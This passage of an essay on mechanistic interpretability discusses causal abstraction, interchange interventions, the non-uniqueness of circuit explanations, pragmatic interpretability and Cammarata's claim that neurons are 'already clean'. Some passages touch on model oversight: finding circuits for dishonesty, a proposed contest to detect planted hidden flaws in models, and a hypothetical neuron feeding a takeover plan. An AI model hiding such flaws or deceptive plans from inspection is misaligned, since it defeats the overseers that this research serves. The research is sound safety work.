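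With such a combination, researchers must also specify what stays fixed. The 17 in the last row comes from holding z = 2q − p constant. Holding q constant instead would give 11.5. Mason's amplifier had the same ambiguity, since the strength of a link depended on which voltage stayed at zero.

A single swap can also succeed by luck. With (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), the algorithm gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Aligning s with q in network B also gives 12, from 1 + 11, although q is not x + y. Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. If x, y and z range from 1 to 10, the wrong alignment of s with p in network B still scores 10%, because it succeeds whenever the two inputs have the same y.

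Large networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers settle for approximate abstraction. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studies GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. It tests five hypotheses at each layer: that the model has added nothing yet, one of the three possible pairs, or all three numbers. An intermediate score is hard to interpret, because the algorithm might be right for only some inputs, or the alignment might capture only part of the variable. To address this, the paper combines several algorithms into one account.

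*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) points out that interchange interventions use only values that actually arise in the model. This is an advantage over setting features to −5 times their usual values, and it partly meets the matching condition of Craver and colleagues. However, an interchange intervention may still combine values from two inputs in a way that never occurs in the model.

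### A checklist for 36 + 59

These accounts suggest five criteria for judging a traced circuit. They give mixed results for the trace of 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Requirement | Question | The trace of 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated phenomenon | What exactly does the circuit explain? | Met |
| Real parts | Do the nodes correspond to things in the original model? | Open |
| Organisation | Do the steps connect the input to the output without gaps? | Incomplete |
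| Intervention | Do changes to the parts have the predicted effects? | Mostly met |
| Scope | For which inputs does the explanation hold? | Partly established |

The phenomenon to be explained is that the model completes one prompt, 36 + 59, with 95. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) argues that studying behaviour should do more than supply a starting point. Researchers often contrast mechanistic work with behavioural work, but errors and unusual cases can help show which mechanism a model uses. For addition, researchers could collect wrong answers. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85 and not 105, whereas a model that computes the last digit exactly and the total only approximately could give either.

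It is harder to say whether the nodes are real parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use Harding's three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and inserting the pattern where it doesn't belong must be able to cause the model to make an error. The lookup feature for last digits of 6 and 9 does well on all three. It is active on such sums, and replacing it with the 9-and-9 feature made the model give the wrong year for a journal volume.

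The feature tracks something the model uses, but it may not be one of the model's own units, because the transcoder may have split a smoother calculation into pieces.

Williams and colleagues add that researchers use "feature" for two things, which philosophers call the vehicle and the content of a representation. The vehicle is the thing inside the network, such as a direction, and the content is what it represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Evidence that a direction affects the output does not confirm that researchers have labelled its content correctly. For example, Ameisen and colleagues first labelled the 6-and-9 feature as a feature for sums ending in 5, so they had found a vehicle but were wrong about its content.

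In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) doubt that anyone can reliably find a model's real parts after training. They write that a sparse feature may reconstruct an activation without being a causal unit in the computation. Their company, Guide Labs, instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to pass its predictions through concepts that people could name. They report benchmark results within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Each of Steerling's logits is an exact sum of contributions from the named concepts and a remainder. But the concepts sit between the transformer and the final matrix, so this sum explains only the last step, not how the transformer arrived at the concepts.

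The 36 + 59 trace leaves gaps in the mechanism's organisation at the frozen attention weights and the error nodes, as attribution graphs usually do. Machamer and colleagues would call a description with missing stages a sketch of a mechanism.

Interventions gave better results. They supported the idea of separate routes, and only one intervention produced a last digit that the explanation did not predict.

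The trace also has a wider scope than most. Plots of 10,000 sums show where each feature is active, and the lookup feature reappears in the journal citation. But a feature can be active on a sum without the answer depending on it. Measuring interchange accuracy over many pairs of sums would show how widely the explanation holds. The accuracy needed depends on what the explanation is used for, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress, since guaranteeing a model's behaviour takes more precision than roughly steering it.

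### Explanations without a parts list

Some philosophers deny that an explanation must map onto parts. Ross argues in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (2015) that some mathematical models explain without meeting Kaplan and Craver's requirement. These "minimal models" leave out the details that distinguish one system from another in order to explain why different systems behave alike. Chirimuuta makes a related case in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014), using calculations that recur in many parts of the brain. Egan defends explanations in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and Neural Mechanisms* that identify the mathematical function a system computes and show how computing it gives the system some ability in its normal surroundings.

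These objections count against the claim that all explanation in neuroscience is mechanistic, but a circuit must still meet the mapping requirement. A researcher who says that a feature for Texas caused the answer "Austin" is making a claim about a part of the model, and the claim is false if the model has no such part.

Barack and Krakauer (2021) offer a more direct alternative in *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain*. One view, which they name after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains thinking through particular neurons and the connections between them. The other, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it through the activity of whole populations of neurons. If each neuron's firing rate is one axis of a space, the population's state is a single point, and thinking consists of movements of that point or transformations from one such space to another. Neurons and connections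 implement these movements, but the explanation need not mention them individually. Barack and Krakauer favour the population view for explaining cognition.

Of the two accounts of how a model finds the last digit of a sum, the lookup table is a circuit of separate parts, and the circle of digits is a population account. The circle has much wider scope because one rule covers every pair of digits. Researchers can still put it to the same tests by treating the angle as a variable in an algorithm, aligning it with a plane in the space of activations, and swapping its value between inputs.

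The population account still doesn't explain how the weights carry out the rotation, which a circuit diagram would have to show. Researchers also can't choose between the population and lookup-table accounts just by swapping one digit for another, because both predict the same last digit every time. The accounts predict different intermediate states. On the circle, 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 arrive at the same point, whereas a lookup table with one entry per pair uses a different entry for each sum before producing 5.

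## Whether a network has one mechanism to find, and whether finding it pays

A lookup table and a circle of digits can both explain how a model finds the last digit of a sum, and researchers hope that further experiments will show which one it uses. They are assuming that the model contains a definite mechanism to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this assumption explicit, arguing that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. Even if they are right, the field's tests might not be strict enough to single out one explanation.

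### Many circuits in one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

To find circuits, they took every subgraph, deleted the rest of the network, and kept the subgraph if it still gave the right answer on all the test data. This left 85 perfect circuits. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, treating activations above some threshold as 1 and those below it as 0. An interpretation counted as valid if each gate's value followed from the values of the gates feeding it. The circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543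 in all.

An invented network with one hidden layer shows how a single circuit can have two interpretations. The inputs a and b are 0 or 1, the hidden neurons are r = ReLU(a + b) and s = ReLU(a + b − 0.5), and the output is 3r − 4s.

| Inputs | r | s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

If the threshold for r is between 0 and 1 and the threshold for s is between 0.5 and 1.5, then r is an OR gate, s is an AND gate, and the output is "r and not s". If the threshold for r is instead between 1 and 2 and the threshold for s is between 0 and 0.5, then r is the AND gate, s is the OR gate, and the output is "s and not r". Both interpretations fit every row of the table.

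An interchange intervention shows which interpretation is right. We run the network on the inputs 1 and 0, but give r the value it has when both inputs are 0. The output becomes 3 × 0 − 4 × 0.5 = −2, which counts as a 0. This is what should happen if r is an OR gate, because the swap changes its value from 1 to 0. If r were an AND gate, its value would already have been 0 and the swap would have made no difference, so the second interpretation is wrong.

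Méloux and colleagues also applied this stricter test to two of the 56 XOR formulas that they thought a network of this depth could compute. They found 159 alignments between formula and neurons that passed perfectly, including some for each formula.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the number of possible explanations rose: the median network went from 38 interpreted circuits to 910,000, and from 8 perfect alignments to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, but the reduction stopped at four gates. Because it stopped so early, it gives only a little hope for language models, which have to do many things with the same neurons.

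The researchers could not list every circuit in a network of realistic size, so they searched only the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits there. Each of these forms a valid circuit for the whole network when joined to the unchanged earlier layers.

These counts probably make the problem look worse than it is. Adding an idle neuron to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit, so many of the 85 may be nearly the same. XOR also has only four possible input pairs, apart from added noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Preferring the smallest circuit would remove some of the duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues report that it still left more than one explanation in their experiments. They accept that larger models may behave differently, but think somebody has to show why.

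Unlike in the simulated lobsters, where different circuits produced the same rhythm, there is only one network here, and every weight is known. The ambiguity is in how to describe it.

### Maps that do the network's work

Part of the ambiguity comes from the map between activations and an algorithm's variables, because researchers have to decide how complicated a combination of neurons they will accept for each variable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if they accept any map that can also run backwards, the test becomes empty. Every algorithm for a task then matches every network that does the task, provided that:

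- one could list the possible inputs one by one, as one could with texts;
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer;
- at every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network does the task correctly.

The argument, in outline, is that each input produces different activations at a layer, so the map can assign to those activations whatever value the algorithm would have calculated for that input. After a swap, the map can translate the new value back into activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. Because the map contains the algorithm, the network never needs to calculate the variable.

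Even a simple map from an algorithm's variables to a network's neurons can make two different algorithms fit the same hidden layer. Suppose the hidden layer only copies three numbers, x, y and z, and the output adds them up. An algorithm that adds x and y first would calculate 14 for the inputs (5, 9, 4). To put this 14 into a run on (1, 2, 3), the map keeps x = 1 and z = 3 and sets the second neuron to 14 − 1 = 13. The network outputs 1 + 13 + 3 = 17, which matches the algorithm's result, 14 + 3. An algorithm that adds y and z first also passes this kind of test, and both pass for every pair of inputs, although the hidden layer does no addition.

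Sutter and colleagues tested whether one could find such maps in practice. They used the Pythia language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, and sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or second one mentioned. The algorithm then outputs the other name. The maps were small reversible networks, which they trained so that the swaps would produce the outputs the algorithm predicts.

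Language models with random weights matched the algorithm on 100% of swaps with these maps, although they could not do the task at all. Such models don't meet the theorem's last condition, so the experiment found the result in a case the proof doesn't cover. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. Linear maps gave a more believable result because their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own.

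Researchers may fail to find a map even when one exists. In another task, comparing pairs of vectors, one algorithm stayed near 50% whichever type of map the researchers trained. The maps for the sentences about names also failed when tested on names absent from their training, apparently because they had learned about particular names rather than the order of names.

One response is to allow only linear maps, since the theorem doesn't apply to them. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when researchers have reason to believe the model stores the relevant features linearly. But researchers often don't know how a model stores a feature, and several studies have found features that models don't store linearly. Linear maps can also do some of the task themselves, as the copied-numbers example shows. Sutter and colleagues saw signs of this when linear maps scored higher than the model's own accuracy.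 They lean towards trusting linear maps more than nonlinear ones, but say they cannot justify this formally.

A perfect score therefore doesn't establish that the model works in one particular way, but this isn't an objection to mechanistic explanation in general. If two explanations pass the same tests but disagree about some further experiment, researchers can run that experiment, as with the swap for the two interpretations of r and s. If they agree about every possible experiment, the choice between them matters little. Méloux and colleagues compare this second case to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

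So the explanations need more constraints, and some are easy to add. Researchers could fit the same type of map to a trained and an untrained model, then test both maps on new names. If the map works only in the trained model, it reflects something produced by training, but if it works equally well in both, its score is not evidence of how the trained model works.

The broader worry about uniqueness would mostly go away if such constraints left only a few candidate explanations of a real language model, and these gave the same predictions for new interventions. If many explanations survived every round of tests and gave different predictions for the next, the worry would become much more serious.

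### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Even if a network has a unique explanation, finding it might not be worth the effort. The practical hope behind the research, as *The Story So Far* describes it, is to find the circuits responsible for dishonesty, hallucination or bias and then redesign them. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers start from a problem that matters for the safety of real models, choose a task on which they can measure progress, and try the simplest methods first.

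The team had been disappointed by progress towards complete understanding. It also thought that researchers can easily mistake an appealing story for an insight when they don't test the story on a practical task. Earlier in 2025, it had found that sparse autoencoders were worse than simple linear classifiers at detecting harmful requests. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions that sparse autoencoders also did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts. It also mentions the general criticism that advanced interpretability methods are often no better than simple ways of analysing data.

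These results are only indirect evidence against circuit tracing. A linear classifier can flag a harmful request without showing what the model does with it, which is what circuit tracing is meant to show. Attribution graphs, however, depend on transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders and may share their weaknesses.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of full understanding. Its author, who took part in the work on sparse circuits, thinks the goal is far from dead, since researchers keep finding simpler and more faithful circuits. The essay also argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on.

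The circuit for closing brackets in the sparse Python models predicted a mistake on long nested lists, and ordinary models turned out to make the same mistake. But the models were small, and somebody could have found the mistake by trying long lists. The example shows that a circuit can suggest where to look, but not that tracing the circuit was the easiest way to find the mistake.

A contest could provide better evidence. Someone would plant hidden flaws in several large models, then give two teams the same number of hours to find them, one with circuit-tracing tools and the other with only prompts, outputs and linear classifiers. If the first team regularly found flaws that the second missed, the pragmatists would have a reason, by their own standards, to return to circuits. If simple methods kept up even as circuit tracing improved, its defenders would have to justify it by benefits that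 have yet to appear.

### Complex systems and their parts

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott raised the more fundamental objection in 2025 that large neural networks are complex systems, whose behaviour comes from so many interacting parts that no short description of the parts can capture it. They prefer to work from the top down, studying patterns of activity across many neurons. Their approach is close to the population view that Barack and Krakauer favour for the brain.

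Some behaviours may have compact circuits even if the network as a whole does not. In Llama 3.1, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the model's ability to match verbs to subjects. But in the tiny language model that Turner, Wu and Batson examined, almost half of a random sample of virtual weights were helpful on average, so a short list of important connections would not have described the model.

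The objection may also apply to some choices of parts but not others. Weather forecasters divide the atmosphere into cells, often several kilometres wide, and calculate how each affects its neighbours, because tracking every molecule would be unmanageable. Researchers who describe a network in terms of features or groups of neurons are looking for a similarly manageable level of description.

The two views differ on how long an explanation must be. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, a description should approach the size of the model itself as it explains more of the model's performance. It would be strong evidence against them if a description far shorter than the weights accounted for most of a large model's performance on many kinds of text. If every small gain in accuracy instead made the description much longer, whatever level of parts researchers chose, there would be little reason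 to hope for a readable circuit diagram of the whole model.

### Are neural networks "already clean"?

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata rejects some of the best-known evidence for feature superposition. He argues that a network's own neurons are mostly understandable units, so researchers can study them directly without first training a transcoder or sparse autoencoder. Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In* and *Curve Circuits*, published the essay on the website of Goodfire, where he now works. He calls the essay informal and its main idea a working hypothesis.

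Cammarata begins with the car circuit in InceptionV1, where a car feature spreads over neurons that mostly detect dogs. He, Olah and their colleagues had taken this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron recovers it and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

He has also reinterpreted the neuron for cat faces and car fronts as a detector of V shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. Olah and colleagues had also listed cat legs, which fit this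 explanation less obviously.

Cammarata thinks most apparently mixed neurons result from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gradually acquires related meanings during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think its meanings were unrelated.

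His experiments with image classifiers test this idea against superposition. When he retrained InceptionV1 with more modern architectural elements but the same size and data, he judged 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. If networks mix unrelated features when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have been the hardest to interpret, but he reports that their neurons had broader meanings, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

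The figures for language models have attracted the most attention:

| Model | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | 1.7% of neurons interpretable |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | About 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | About 90% of "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |

(A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity.)

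The blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The two GPT-2 XL results at least concern the same model, so the increase between them must come from better tools or a looser standard. The percentages alone can't show how much comes from each.

Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on how many of a neuron's weaker activations one includes and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still seem to him to have more than one meaning.

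Other researchers were also sceptical. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought it made none of the underlying problems easier, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay gives the public too rosy a view of the field. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah as once suggesting that much of what neural networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

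That last question is the most important one for circuit tracing. Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that contributes to a plan to take over the world only when a neuron for socks is also active. The 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion pairs, and labelling each neuron correctly would not show which pairs matter. Labels would supply the nodes of a circuit but not its connections, and they would not explain why attention heads attend where they do. The nodes would also be imperfect, because if 90% of neurons have one main function, a typical circuit of 200 neurons would contain about 20 that don't.

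Cammarata expects these problems to become easier as the work proceeds. He compares a network to a crossword, where each answer limits the possible answers around it, so understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts related to, say, deception. He also considers the idea that studying neurons might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls it highly speculative.

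He and his colleagues planned to publish technical results on language models. Other researchers would need those results to check the figures. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with the company, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

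A blind test would address the dispute about loose definitions. One group would describe a random sample of neurons, and another would use only those descriptions to predict when the neurons respond to new text, including when they respond weakly. The groups would then repeat this for random directions in activation space. Nanda's objection would be hard to maintain if the descriptions predicted responses well for neurons but badly for random directions, and if changing a neuron had the effects its description suggests. If the predictions were about as good for random directions, the 90% would reflect the ingenuity of the people and models writing the descriptions. The claim about superposition needs a different test. Finding one neuron that demonstrably recovers the car feature from the dog neurons would refute Cammarata's new account of that circuit, while searching many networks thoroughly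 and finding none would support it.
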